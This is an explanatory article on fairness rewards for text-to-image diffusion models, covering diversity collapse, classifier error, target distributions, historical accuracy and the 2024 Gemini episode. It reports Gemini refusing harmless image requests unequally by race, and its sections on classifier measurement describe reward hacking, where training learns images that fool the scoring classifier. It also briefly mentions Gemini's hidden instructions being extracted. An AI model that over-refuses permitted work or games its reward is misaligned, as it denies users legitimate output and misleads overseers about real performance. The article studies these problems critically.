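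The first is the objective itself. The KL formula multiplies each picture's original probability by exp(reward/β), so small differences in reward can become large differences in probability. If two pictures start out equally likely and have rewards of 0.85 and 0.80, a β of 0.1 makes the first 1.6 times as likely as the second, and a β of 0.01 makes it 148 times as likely. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the single picture with the highest reward. Mathematicians call such a distribution a Dirac delta, hence the paper's title.

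The second cause is that the model learns only from pictures its current version generates. The KL penalty can push the model back toward its original mix, but the penalty is also calculated from those pictures. Once the model stops generating a certain kind of picture, the data for the next update contains no evidence that it is missing.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect by training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore. The diversity figures use DreamSim, a program that estimates how similar two pictures look:

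| Training method | Diversity | PickScore reward (rescaled to 0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.647 | 0.173 |
| GRPO | 0.376 | 0.735 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.401 | 0.741 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.440 | 0.859 |
| DRIFT | 0.469 | 0.913 |

Ordinary GRPO lost 42 percent of the original diversity, and adding the KL penalty reduced the loss only to 38 percent. DiverseGRPO (CVPR 2026), which clusters similar pictures and strengthens the KL penalty in the early stages, lost 32 percent. DRIFT lost 28 percent and reached the highest reward, though Liu and colleagues, who developed DRIFT, ran this comparison themselves. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, GRPO lost about half the diversity and DRIFT about a quarter.

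DRIFT makes three changes to GRPO. It generates twice as many pictures as it needs and trains on a half whose rewards are tightly clustered, which removes extreme rewards. It adds random noise to the prompt's embedding during training, mostly in the early denoising steps that determine the overall layout. It also gives each picture a bonus for differing from the others in its group, and caps the bonus so that broken pictures don't receive a large one just for looking strange.

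Liu and colleagues present a proof that the bonus does not change which model is best. However, their formula for a complete generation adds the finished picture's diversity to its reward, so the bonus can change which pictures training favors. If it couldn't, it would be of little use against collapse.

These experiments used human-preference rewards. DRIFT's first change, which removes outliers, might not suit a fairness reward. When a set of 16 pictures is split 12/2/1/1 among four groups, the pictures from the two smallest groups have the most extreme rewards, so removing outliers could discard the pictures the model needs to learn from.

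### Balanced groups of similar people

Group balance and visual variety are different properties. A set of 16 portraits that shows only four faces, one from each skin-tone group and each repeated four times, has little variety but gets a perfect parity distance of 0 and a perfect Fairness Score of 1. Sixteen portraits of light-skinned men of different ages, in different clothes and places, would vary widely but have the worst possible balance.

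Entropy, the measure of unpredictability behind *HoloFair*'s scores, separates the two:

H(picture) = H(group) + H(picture within its group).

A fairness reward raises only the first term, variety between groups. Suppose a model draws four groups in the ratio 12:2:1:1, with 256 equally likely faces in each group. Variety between groups is then 1.2 bits, and variety within each group is 8 bits. If training makes the groups equal but leaves only 16 faces in each, the first rises to 2 bits and the second falls to 4. Every fairness measure improves, but overall variety drops from 9.2 bits to 6, equivalent to going from about 580 equally likely faces to 64.

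In theory, a reward that depends only on a picture's group shouldn't reduce the variety of faces within that group. It multiplies the probability of every picture in the group by the same factor, so their relative probabilities don't change. But if other parts of training reduce variety, the fairness reward won't prevent or reverse this, because a model that generates only four different faces for a group gets the same reward as one that generates a thousand.

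MultiMaxPO could also push each group toward a single, stereotyped look, because it gives the most credit to the picture that CLIP matches most strongly to that group. For example, a face that CLIP matches strongly to Indian people gets more credit than an equally realistic face with a weaker match. Onoda and colleagues state that their method does not add variety beyond the groups chosen in advance, and they did not measure how much the generated people within each group differ.

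### Comparing pictures with a balanced set of photos

One reward from 2024 addresses both properties at once. Miao, Wang and colleagues, in *Training Diffusion Models Towards Diverse Image Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, compare a set of generated pictures with a small set of balanced reference photos. For eyeglasses, for example, the reference set contains 25 photos of people with glasses and 25 of people without. The program converts all the pictures into numerical features with CLIP and computes

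Diversity Reward = 2 · S(generated, reference) − S(generated, generated) − S(reference, reference),

where S is the average similarity between pictures from the two sets. The first term rewards pictures that resemble the reference photos, and the second penalizes generated pictures that resemble one another. The third is constant. Each picture's own reward is the difference it makes to the set's score, which the program finds by leaving the picture out and computing the score again.

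This reward would penalize a model that drew the same face for everyone in a group, which a count of groups would miss. It also needs no attribute classifier during training. The disadvantage is that the reference photos define every aspect of the desired variety, including backgrounds, lighting and hairstyles. The face photos come from CelebA, a set of celebrity photos, so a model could learn to draw a better mix of people but also to make them look like celebrities.

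Miao and colleagues first tested the reward on a model that generates pictures of ImageNet categories, such as animal species. They measured recall, the share of real pictures that resemble something the model can generate, and precision, the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones. At a guidance scale of 3, recall rose from 40.4 to 49.3 percent, while precision fell only from 82.1 to 81.3 percent. The paper reports a larger gain in recall at a guidance scale of 4, from 36.2 to 47.7 percent. That result is less certain, because the paper gives the same recall and precision after training for a different experiment.

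The team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the prompt "a headshot of a person" and tested it with 200 pictures. The divergence from an equal split of men and women fell from 0.343 to 0.001, equivalent to a change from about 89/11 to 52/48. A perfectly balanced generator would average about 0.0025 on 200 pictures, so the result is as good as this test can show. However, the team tested only one prompt and showed the variety of the faces only through examples. To use this method for occupations, developers might need balanced photos of dentists, mechanics and many others.

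### Side effects on other attributes

Balancing one attribute can skew another, even if the model keeps all its variety within each group. Suppose 70 percent of a model's pictures show White people and 30 percent show people from three other groups. Women make up half of the White group and a quarter of each other group, or 42.5 percent overall. If training gives all four groups equal shares and leaves the mix within each group unchanged, the share of women falls to about 31 percent.

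Shen and colleagues found side effects of this kind in their experiments. Training for racial balance alone widened the gender gap, from roughly an 84/16 split to 87/13. Training for both gender and race reduced the share of old people from 20 to 15 percent. The second effect is easy to miss because a test limited to gender and race would show only improvement. Adding age to the training target solves this problem, but no practical list can include every attribute that might shift.

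A reward that corrects a skew on the training prompts can also worsen the skew on other prompts if they originally leaned the other way. For prompts that mention only "a person", the original FLUX.1-dev generated 91 percent women in a sample by Onoda and colleagues, but for occupations it generated 65 percent men. When they trained it for gender balance on the "person" prompts, the count-based reward increased the share of men on those prompts and also raised it to 71 percent for occupations. With MultiMaxPO, the share of men for occupations stayed at 65 percent.

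### Prompts that need no correction

Many prompts don't mention people, and a model trained mostly on portraits might start adding people to those pictures. To check this, Onoda and colleagues generated eight pictures for each of 80 prompts for objects, landscapes, animals and similar subjects. A vision-language model detected a person in 2.2 percent of the original model's pictures and 1.6 percent of those from MultiMaxPO. Both models had a PickScore of 0.870. Chen and colleagues also found no visible damage to pictures from general prompts, such as those for a café or a subway, but they looked at only five prompts and reported no scores.

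Prompts that name a group are a harder test, because the model must not apply the balancing it learned. PopAlign is one of the few methods measured on such prompts, and its error rate rose from about 1 in 500 pictures to 1 in 50.

An increase of that size could result from a general shift toward underrepresented groups. If the original model drew a woman in 0.2 percent of pictures for "a male doctor", multiplying the odds of a woman by ten would raise that to 2 percent. On a neutral prompt, the same shift would raise the share of women from 10 to 53 percent. So a model can change a lot on neutral prompts and still follow explicit ones most of the time.

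Neither Fair-GRPO's nor MultiMaxPO's published tests include prompts that name a group. Their stable CLIP scores don't show whether the models still draw the group a prompt asks for, because those scores come from prompts that leave gender and race open. Researchers could easily test this by adding a group to the existing occupation prompts, as in "a portrait of a male dentist", and using the same classifiers to count how often the model draws someone outside that group.

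## How far can the reported gains be trusted?

Almost every fairness score reported so far comes from attribute classifiers, and similar classifiers supplied the training signal. A higher score can therefore mean either that the model generates a more even mix of people or that it has learned to generate images the classifier mislabels. Even a real improvement may be limited to prompts that closely resemble the training prompts.

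### How mistakes change a measured share

Suppose a model draws 90 men and 10 women, and a classifier gets gender wrong 10 percent of the time. It labels 81 of the men correctly and mistakes one of the women for a man, so it counts 82 men and 18 women. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, give the general formula. In simpler notation, it is

measured share of women = p · a + (1 − p) · (1 − b),

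where p is the true share of women, a is the fraction of women the classifier labels correctly, and b is the same fraction for men.

If the classifier mislabels both groups at the same rate, its errors move every measured share toward 50 percent. Suppose that rate is 10 percent and training changes the true split from 90/10 to 70/30. The classifier then reports a change from 82/18 to 66/34. This understates the improvement by 4 percentage points, but it gives the correct proportional reduction in imbalance, because the distance from an even split halves in both cases.

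Unequal error rates do more harm because they change the gender mix that the reward favors. Suppose a classifier mistakes 20 percent of women for men but never mistakes men for women. It will count equal numbers of each when 62.5 percent of the people are women. A reward for balance that uses this classifier would train the model toward that mix, and a test with the same classifier would show perfect balance.

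To measure these errors in practice, Teo and colleagues paid people to label about 9,000 faces from StyleGAN2, an older type of image generator. According to these labels, 64.2 percent of the faces were women. Two of the classifiers they tested gave these results:

| Classifier | Women labeled correctly | Men labeled correctly | Measured share of women | Share after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
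| ResNet-18 | 94.7% | 98.3% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| VGG-16 | 80.1% | 91.9% | 53.2% | 63.6% |

The correction solves the formula for the true share:

p = [measured share − (1 − b)] / [a − (1 − b)].

VGG-16 made a clear skew look almost balanced. ResNet-18 is about 97 percent accurate, but its measured share was still 3.2 points too low, an error of 5 percent relative to the true share. Teo and colleagues point out that three earlier methods for reducing bias had reported relative improvements of only 0.32 to 2.35 percent. This comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because the same mistakes affect the scores before and after training and partly cancel out. The main gains from fairness rewards are also much larger. But the correction needs the right values of a and b, which fine-tuning can change.

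### Accuracy on generated faces

Chen and colleagues tested SpaFreq, the classifier behind Fair-GRPO, on 518 generated portraits that people had labeled. It got gender right for 97.9 percent of them, age for 95.4 percent and race for 92.3 percent. All three were right for 89.7 percent, compared with 77.8 percent for the FairFace classifier. Including about 20,000 generated portraits in SpaFreq's training data helped a lot. A classifier the team trained only on the real photographs in the FairFace dataset was 87.2 percent accurate for gender, 83.6 percent for age and 84.8 percent for race.

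The test portraits apparently came from the same eight generators as the 20,000 training portraits. Fair-GRPO fine-tuned two models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and neither is among those eight. SpaFreq's accuracy on pictures from the fine-tuned models is therefore unknown.

A classifier's mistakes can also be concentrated in one group. When Onoda and colleagues tested CLIP on real photographs, it labeled 212 of 500 White faces as Latino, so they draw no conclusions from its counts of White or Latino faces alone.

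A less accurate classifier usually makes a skewed model look fairer. Suppose 80 percent of a model's pictures show White people and 5 percent show each of four other groups, so the true Fairness Score is 0.25. If a classifier has SpaFreq's 92.3 percent accuracy for every group and spreads its mistakes evenly, the measured score is 0.32. With the 76.7 percent accuracy that Onoda and colleagues found for CLIP, the measured score is 0.47. Scores from papers that use different classifiers are therefore hard to compare. The same pictures from the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.286 with a vision-language model, 0.423 with CLIP and 0.494 with FairFace.

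*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), an audit of generated faces, reports that most mistakes about age are between neighboring age groups. Fair-GRPO's age reward has boundaries at 30 and 60, so a model could increase its reward by making people in their late fifties look slightly older, without generating anyone who looks 80.

Some audits check their classifier only briefly. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) used DeepFace to label the gender of people in 8,100 images, and one author reviewed 50 of the images and agreed with 48 labels. A sample this small is compatible with an error rate from about 0.5 to 14 percent. Errors of that size would not overturn the audit's central finding, a male share of 76.4 percent, because mistakes spread evenly across men and women would make the skew look smaller than it is. But a check on 50 images is too small to confirm an improvement of a few percentage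 points.

### Pictures that mislead the classifier

Fine-tuning could also leave the split at 90 men and 10 women but make the men harder to classify. If the classifier then mislabels 28 percent of the men as women, up from 10 percent, the measured split is 66/34, and the score is the same as after a real change to 70/30.

Shen and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained the denoising network with the classifier's gradient. The classifier labeled some of the resulting faces as one gender, but the paper's lead author saw them as the other. Since only one person judged the faces, it is hard to know how common the problem was.

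When Shen and colleagues trained the denoising network, the gender gap fell about as much as when they trained the text encoder, but the pictures stayed much closer to the originals, with an average CLIP similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.77. This could be harmless, since changing the gender of the person pictured does not require a new background. But small pixel changes that fool a classifier would also reduce the measured gap while keeping the pictures close to the originals. They calculated the gaps with a classifier they had not used in training, so a second classifier may not be enough to detect this problem.

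A policy gradient does not use the classifier's gradient, so it cannot directly calculate which pixels to change. But it still reinforces any picture that happens to score well. DDPO, for example, reinforced pictures of animals with garbled numbers above them.

Onoda and colleagues provide the clearest measurements for a fairness reward. They trained MultiMaxPO with different values of k, the size of the sets in its objective, and scored the results with CLIP, which had supplied the reward, and with two programs that had not:

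| Scoring program | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 | k = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (used in training) | 0.440 | 0.575 | 0.664 | 0.683 | 0.703 |
| Vision-language model | 0.275 | 0.571 | 0.642 | 0.635 | 0.629 |
| FairFace | 0.517 | 0.683 | 0.773 | 0.759 | 0.759 |

All three scores rise steeply up to k = 5, so most of the gain does not depend on CLIP. Beyond that, only CLIP's score keeps rising, which suggests that the further gains were specific to CLIP. The small declines in the other two scores could be chance, because each value of k had only one training run. Onoda and colleagues used k = 5 for their main race experiments, although k = 13 gave the highest CLIP score.

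They also checked how often the three programs agree. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.37 to 0.45 for pairs of programs on the original model's pictures. After training for racial balance, it rose to between 0.49 and 0.56. If the model had mainly exploited CLIP's mistakes, agreement would probably have fallen. For pictures where all three programs chose the same race, the Fairness Score rose from 0.284 to 0.695.

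All three programs agreed on 53 to 80 percent of the pictures that FairFace labeled White, Black or Asian, but on only 14 to 26 percent of those it labeled Indian or Latino. The reported increases for Indian and Latino people are therefore less certain than the increase for Asian people.

The programs are also not fully independent. Onoda and colleagues chose CLIP's descriptions of each race by testing them on labeled photographs from FairFace, the dataset on which the FairFace classifier was trained. Chen and colleagues also trained classifiers on this dataset, as did Shen and colleagues. A systematic error in its labels could affect the rewards and the tests in all three papers.

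Chen and colleagues looked for reward hacking by comparing the training reward with MGBI, their overall fairness index, at several points during training. Both rose steadily, with MGBI reaching about 0.67, and they concluded that the model avoided reward hacking. The test prompts differed from the training prompts, so this comparison could reveal a gain limited to the training prompts. But both numbers depend on SpaFreq's labels, so a model that had learned to exploit SpaFreq's labeling errors would raise both.

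### Other wordings and other scenes

Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change how often the pictures show women. Teo and colleagues had people label pictures from Stable Diffusion. Women appeared in 22.6 percent of those generated from "A photo with the face of one person" and 54.8 percent of those from "A photo with the face of a person". Because people did the labeling, classifier error cannot explain this difference. A correction that works for one wording may therefore work less well for another.

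Onoda and colleagues trained on prompts that begin "a photo of the face of a person", and their main test prompts are very similar. They also tried three other wordings with the same 200 occupations. The table gives the Fairness Scores for race from FairFace, using one training run per method:

| Test prompt | Original model | Count-based reward | MultiMaxPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of the face of a [occupation], a person | 0.494 | 0.578 | 0.773 |
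| a professional headshot of a [occupation] | 0.332 | 0.366 | 0.448 |
| a portrait of a [occupation] | 0.458 | 0.514 | 0.571 |
| a candid photo of a [occupation] at work | 0.558 | 0.585 | 0.667 |

MultiMaxPO's gain over the original model is 0.28 on the familiar prompt but only about 0.11 on each of the other wordings. Its lead over the count-based reward shrinks from 0.20 to between 0.06 and 0.08. Even after training, its headshots are less balanced than the original model's pictures for the familiar prompt.

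*HoloFair* does not make clear how unfamiliar the test wording was to the model. The main text describes the 10,000 training prompts as neutral, but an appendix describes training prompts that contain loaded words, though not the same ones as in the test. If the model was trained on "hostile", for example, a test with "aggressive" is easier than it would be after training on only neutral prompts.

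More varied training prompts can help the gains carry over to new prompts. When Shen and colleagues trained only on occupations in a fixed template, the race gap shrank much less on captions from LAION than on prompts from the template. They then added prompts for sports, personal descriptions and occupations in different styles and settings. On 19 new captions describing occupations in different styles and settings, the race gap fell from 0.37 to 0.19 and the gender gap from 0.41 to 0.31. The broader training also seemed to produce more people with a blend of male and female features, whom a two-category classifier still has to label as men or women.

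The gender experiment on FLUX.1-dev failed because the training prompts leaned toward women and the occupations toward men. MultiMaxPO improved balance on the training prompts, where the share that produced both genders in 16 pictures rose from 48 to 62 percent. But on occupations, the Fairness Score was 0.705 before training and 0.701 afterward. CLIP and FairFace agreed on gender for about 98 percent of the pictures, so classifier error does not explain the failure. When Onoda and colleagues trained on 1,000 prompts that named other occupations, the score rose to 0.795.

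When pictures show several people, a model can score well on fairness even if each picture lacks diversity. In tests on pictures of three people, the model that Shen and colleagues trained to reduce both gender and race bias had a race gap of 0.19, down from 0.44. But this measure pools the faces from all the pictures, so a model that drew three men in half of its pictures and three women in the other half would get a perfect gender score. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön measured diversity both across and within pictures for Embedding Arithmetic, which steers generation without a reward. On FLUX.1-dev, the pooled race skew fell from 0.75 to 0.08, but a measure of the mix of race and gender within each picture also fell, from 0.52 to 0.29.

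### What the scores leave out

The main experiments with fairness rewards measure skin tone, gender, age or race, and those that include gender use only two categories, men and women. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that fixed categories do not improve the representation of people with non-binary gender identities or mixed racial backgrounds. They add that public datasets for non-binary people are lacking and that it is hard to define what such a group looks like.

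Merged categories can hide whole groups. Chen and colleagues put Middle Eastern and Latino people under "Others" because human labelers agreed least about these two groups and classifiers were much less accurate when the groups were kept separate. In the tests by Onoda and colleagues, FairFace estimates the probability that a face is Middle Eastern, but the program deletes that estimate and rescales the other probabilities, so a face rated 60 percent Middle Eastern, 25 percent White and 15 percent Latino would count as White.

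Most of these classifiers also judge people by their faces. Shen and colleagues warn that relying on faces can ignore other characteristics and marginalize people with atypical facial features. *HoloFair* leaves out pictures with partly hidden faces, so its scores don't account for who appears in those pictures.

Pinterest's reward, Fair-GRPO and MultiMaxPO do not measure disability, body type, culture or the settings in which people appear. A model that always drew female doctors with children and male doctors in operating rooms could get a perfect score for gender. Shen and colleagues give another example: the prompt "appetizing food" may produce mostly Western dishes. A face classifier can't measure this bias in pictures without faces.

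Adding more attributes to the fairness reward would require classifiers that recognize them equally well for everyone. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, a classifier for attractiveness misclassified 23 percent of female faces and 9 percent of male faces. If a reward used this classifier to encourage drawing attractive men and women equally often, it would rely on distorted counts.

Human judgments could test the gains without relying on a classifier, but few studies have collected them. Pinterest asked people to compare sets of six pictures, while Onoda and colleagues leave human evaluation to future work. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön tested their own steering method with human raters, who completed 65 sessions. The raters judged the method's pictures to show more diverse people than a competing method's 88 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the competitor. Agreement between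 raters was 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so people can judge diversity fairly consistently when the differences are large. Researchers could use the same kind of comparison for pictures from before and after reward training.

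## What distribution should the model aim for, and who decides?

A fairness reward pushes a model toward a target distribution, and someone has to choose that target. Most training methods described so far aim for equal shares. The main alternatives are real-world shares, a mix set by the user or the company that deploys the model, and no target. The choice is partly moral and political, so better training methods cannot settle it.

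### Four targets for one occupation

The targets can be far apart, as they are for nursing. About 87 percent of US registered nurses are women, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In Girrbach and colleagues' audit of FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 models, women appeared in 96 percent of the images of nursing jobs.

| Target | Women | Women in a set of 16 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 96% | 15 |
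| Shares in the US nursing workforce | about 87% | 14 |
| Equal shares | 50% | 8 |
| Mix set by the user or deployer | any | any |

Even matching the workforce would require some correction, because the models exaggerate the female majority. Under the KL formula, the bonus for pictures of men would have to be about 1.28β to reach the workforce share and 3.18β to reach equal shares.

Equal shares nearly match the whole population for gender, but they can be very different from it for race. With the five categories that Onoda and colleagues use, equal shares would make a fifth of all generated nurses South Asian. People of South Asian origin are about 2 percent of the US population and almost a quarter of the world's, so someone has to choose which population the model should match.

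### Arguments for and against each target

One argument for equal shares is that a neutral prompt gives no reason to favor one group, and the model usually has no information about who is asking. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* argues that offering several kinds of people makes the user more likely to be satisfied the first time. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* makes the related argument that repeated requests for "a successful person" should together produce a diverse set of people. Equal shares are also practical because no statistics exist for most prompts, such as "someone walking a dog".

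One objection to equal shares is that they depend on the list of groups. If a developer splits one of five groups in two, the combined share of its members rises from a fifth to a third. Some critics object to demographic categories altogether. They argue that race and gender are social categories with disputed boundaries, and that a reward based on them treats them as facts that a program can identify from a face. Chen and colleagues accept that such categories are reductive and that demographic classifiers can be misused, and they plan to restrict their classifiers and data to research. They also suggest that future work use continuous measures such as skin-tone scales. Onoda and colleagues write that their method optimizes coverage of predefined categories, which is not the same as fairness in a broader social sense. The main reply to these critics is that a developer who refuses to use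 categories cannot measure or reduce the skew.

If the target matches real-world shares, a company doesn't have to decide what society should look like. A set of nurse images that is 87 percent female can also be defended as accurate. But the workforce reflects past barriers as well as people's preferences, and pictures that reproduce its makeup may help preserve it. Shen and colleagues argue that images strongly and lastingly influence how people think and behave. But they do not conclude that every target should give groups equal shares, because ideas of fairness differ between contexts.

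Much of this disagreement depends on what a set of pictures is for. If people read 16 pictures of nurses as a description of the profession, equal numbers of men and women are misleading. If they read them as 16 options to choose from, there is little reason for 14 to be women. The same pictures can serve both purposes, for example in a textbook and in a search for a stock photo.

Letting users set the demographic mix accommodates different purposes. A hospital in Lagos and one in Oslo could each ask for images of staff who look like their own. But most people never change a default, so someone still has to choose one. A deployer could also use the same setting to exclude a group by setting its target to zero. Training with a reward builds the target into the model's weights, so a user who wants a different mix needs another version of the model, a more specific prompt or a method that steers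 each batch.

If developers leave the model alone, they do not impose a view of society or introduce new errors by trying to correct old ones, and users can still name the group they want. But the result is not neutral. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias* (Contreras, 2025) tested 13 commercial models with 75 gender-neutral prompts and found that they amplified occupational gender stereotypes. "No intervention" is also hard to define for a model that has already gone through other training. In the video experiments by Cai and colleagues, one human-preference reward raised the share of men and another lowered it, so a developer who uses either reward changes the mix of people without choosing a target.

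### Can training reach an unequal target?

Shen and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to draw 75 percent young and 25 percent old people for every occupation, with "old" meaning roughly 40 and over. The same training also aimed for equal shares by gender and race. They used their alignment loss, which trains with a classifier's gradient, rather than reinforcement learning.

| Model | Old people, average over occupations | Standard deviation between occupations | Gender gap | Race gap |
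|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.2% | 26.3 points | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Trained for gender and race | 14.7% | 21.6 points | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Trained for gender, race and age | 24.8% | 9.1 points | 0.15 | 0.09 |

The average is almost exactly on target, and adding the age target did not weaken the other corrections. The standard deviation across occupations is more informative, because the original model's average was already within five points of the target even though its occupations varied widely. For example, it drew senators only as old people. Training brought most occupations close to 25 percent, but the remaining spread of 9.1 points is larger than the roughly 5.6 points that chance alone would produce even with 60 pictures per occupation, the smallest number used in the paper's main tests.

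The experiment also shows the limits of using one target for every prompt, because the method can meet a target that makes little sense for a particular prompt. For "senator", the target is for three out of every four people to be under 40, although very few real US senators are that young.

The two reinforcement learning methods from 2026 allow unequal targets, but neither paper tested one on images. Chen and colleagues give a version of Fair-GRPO's reward that compares each group's count with its desired count. Changing the desired count can reverse the direction of training. For example, if 16 pictures of nurses show 12 women and 4 men, each picture of a man gets a reward of +0.69 when the target is equal shares. When the target is the workforce share, each gets −0.65, because 4 men is more than the target of about 2.

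Chen and colleagues write that this general version gives their original reward when the target is equal shares. Both formulas do score a balanced set at zero, but their rewards otherwise differ in size. In the example, the original formula gives men +1.10 and women −1.10, while the general one gives +0.69 and −0.41. Normalizing the rewards would remove much of this difference for two groups, but not necessarily for five. The good results for Fair-GRPO are therefore only indirect evidence that the general version works.

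For MultiMaxPO, Onoda and colleagues varied the weights of the groups only in their toy model and kept them equal in every image experiment. According to their coverage formula, a target share t requires a weight proportional to

1 / (1 − t)^(k−1),

where k is the size of the sets in the objective. For 87 percent women and k = 2, women would need 6.7 times the weight of men. In practice, the rescaling step gets in the way when there are only two groups. If the classifier is certain of its labels, the credits for the two genders cancel out in most sets when the weights are equal, so with unequal weights the group with the larger weight wins in all these sets, whatever the current mix. A target of 60 percent women would therefore probably produce far more than 60 percent.

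Small target shares are also hard to learn from small sets of pictures. A model that draws exactly 13 percent men will produce no men in about 11 percent of its 16-picture sets, and a model that meets a 2 percent target for a group will leave that group out of about 72 percent of them. Training toward real-world shares would need larger sets, or an average over many sets, to distinguish a model that has reached the target from one that never draws the group.

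### Historical accuracy

Some prompts, such as "the founding fathers," imply a race or gender without naming one. Onoda and colleagues acknowledge that their equal target does not suit such prompts. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a diversity instruction is added to them anyway, using 756 groups of participants in historical events. They used GPT-4o to propose the events and to label each group's race or gender from Wikipedia passages. Two people checked 130 entries and judged about 93 percent of the labels correct.

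The team asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 to draw each group, with and without an added phrase such as "from diverse racial groups". FairFace then classified every face in the picture. These are the results for race with DALL-E 3:

| Prompt | Most common race correct | Races present or absent correct | Surplus of races shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event and group only | 77.4% | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| With first diversity phrase | 72.3% | 56.6% | 2.0 |
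| With second diversity phrase | 72.2% | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| Second phrase plus facts from Wikipedia | 81.1% | 69.5% | 1.0 |

The last column, calculated from the paper's diversity score, gives the average number of races, out of seven, that appeared in the pictures but not in the historical group. The diversity phrases raised this number by almost one. Some of the extra races in the first row may be FairFace errors, since a single mislabeled face can add a race, but the same classifier scored every row.

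The first phrase also appears to have lowered accuracy for gender, but the paper prints identical scores for DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 in that condition, so one set is probably a copying error. With the second phrase, the share of genders that DALL-E 3 correctly showed or left out fell from 78.4 to 69.7 percent.

The test is somewhat unfair, because the prompt asked for diversity and the models partly produced it. It better represents a system that adds such a phrase without the user's knowledge. The last row of the table is more encouraging. When Wan and colleagues had a language model look up who took part in the event and add this to the prompt, the pictures were more accurate than those made without any diversity phrase.

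A fairness reward could cause the same kind of error if a correction learned from portraits of dentists and plumbers carried over to historical scenes. The published tests of Fair-GRPO and MultiMaxPO do not include such scenes. Developers could add them to the training prompts with their own targets, or penalize any change from the original model on them. Both remedies require someone to decide which prompts are historical, and the penalty would also preserve the original model's mistakes about those scenes.

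### Gemini in February 2024

The best-known failure of a diversity intervention happened in a commercial product, Google's Gemini app. In early February 2024, Google added the ability to generate pictures of people, using the Imagen 2 model, and switched it off about three weeks later. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that users had found Gemini drew the US Founding Fathers as people of color, and that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke".

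In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained the failure. Because Gemini has users all over the world, Google tuned the feature to show a range of people when users asked for images of football players or someone walking a dog. It failed to account for prompts where the images clearly should not show a range. The model also became far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan wrote that users who ask for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly what they ask for.

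The refusals affected racial groups unequally. Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* describes a user who asked for a White family and was told that Gemini could not specify ethnicity or race, although it did produce a picture of a Black family. Many critics objected to this more than to the historical errors, because the system treated people differently by race even though its stated aim was to prevent discrimination. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the responses had shown bias and were "completely unacceptable", according to Michigan Public (2024).

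Raghavan mentions "tuning" but does not name a technique. Outside evidence suggests that Gemini rewrote users' prompts. Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* reports that the AI expert Peter Gostev got Gemini to reveal its hidden instructions and saw that it added ethnicities to users' requests. The AI Incident Database also says Gemini seemed to insert such terms, as OpenAI had done with DALL-E since July 2022. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* considers prompt rewriting likely but not certain, and blames brittle technology rather than a "woke conspiracy".

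There is no public evidence that Google used a fairness reward, so the episode is not a test of reward training. The two explanations can also both be true. The errors can be accidental while the decision to vary people's race by default is deliberate, and critics may reasonably oppose that decision.

### What OpenAI says now

OpenAI has changed how it describes its goal. In 2022 it said that DALL-E would "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population" when a prompt left race and gender open. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) instead states that there is no single correct balance. OpenAI wants pictures to eventually suit the user's location, and users can already specify attributes in the prompt or in their settings.

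The addendum compares DALL-E 3 with GPT-4o's image generator, which is not a diffusion model. These figures are for prompts about one person, except for the last row:

| Measure | DALL-E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 14% | 21% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Prompts that gave both genders in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts that gave more than one race in 20 tries | 52% | 85% |
| Historical and similar prompts with the expected people | 92% | 97% |

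The newer model was both more varied and more accurate on prompts such as "The founding fathers", so variety and accuracy do not have to conflict, although OpenAI does not explain which changes produced the improvement. When a user asks for specific attributes, the model should provide them even if the result is historically wrong.

OpenAI's measures still favor equal shares. One of its two key metrics is entropy, which is highest when all groups appear equally often, and the company says it will work to raise it. GPT-4o's entropy for gender was 0.27, which corresponds to about a 95/5 split within a typical prompt, much more lopsided than the overall 79/21 split.

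The addendum mentions adding more diverse examples to the later stages of training as a future improvement, but it does not mention a fairness reward. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, do not mention one either. Both report tests for violent and sexual pictures, among others, but no test of demographic balance. OpenAI may still run such tests, but outsiders can no longer follow its progress from these documents.

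Outside audits provide some evidence of the distributions models produce. In Balestrio's 2026 audit, nearly all the people in images from one Google model and one OpenAI model had light skin. Whatever targets the two companies have in mind, that result is far from both equal shares of each skin tone and the mix in the world's population.

### Government rules and public disclosure

The US government has taken a position against some interventions. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which cites image generators that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order directs federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that developers should not build into a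 model's answers. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and to ask vendors for documents such as model cards.

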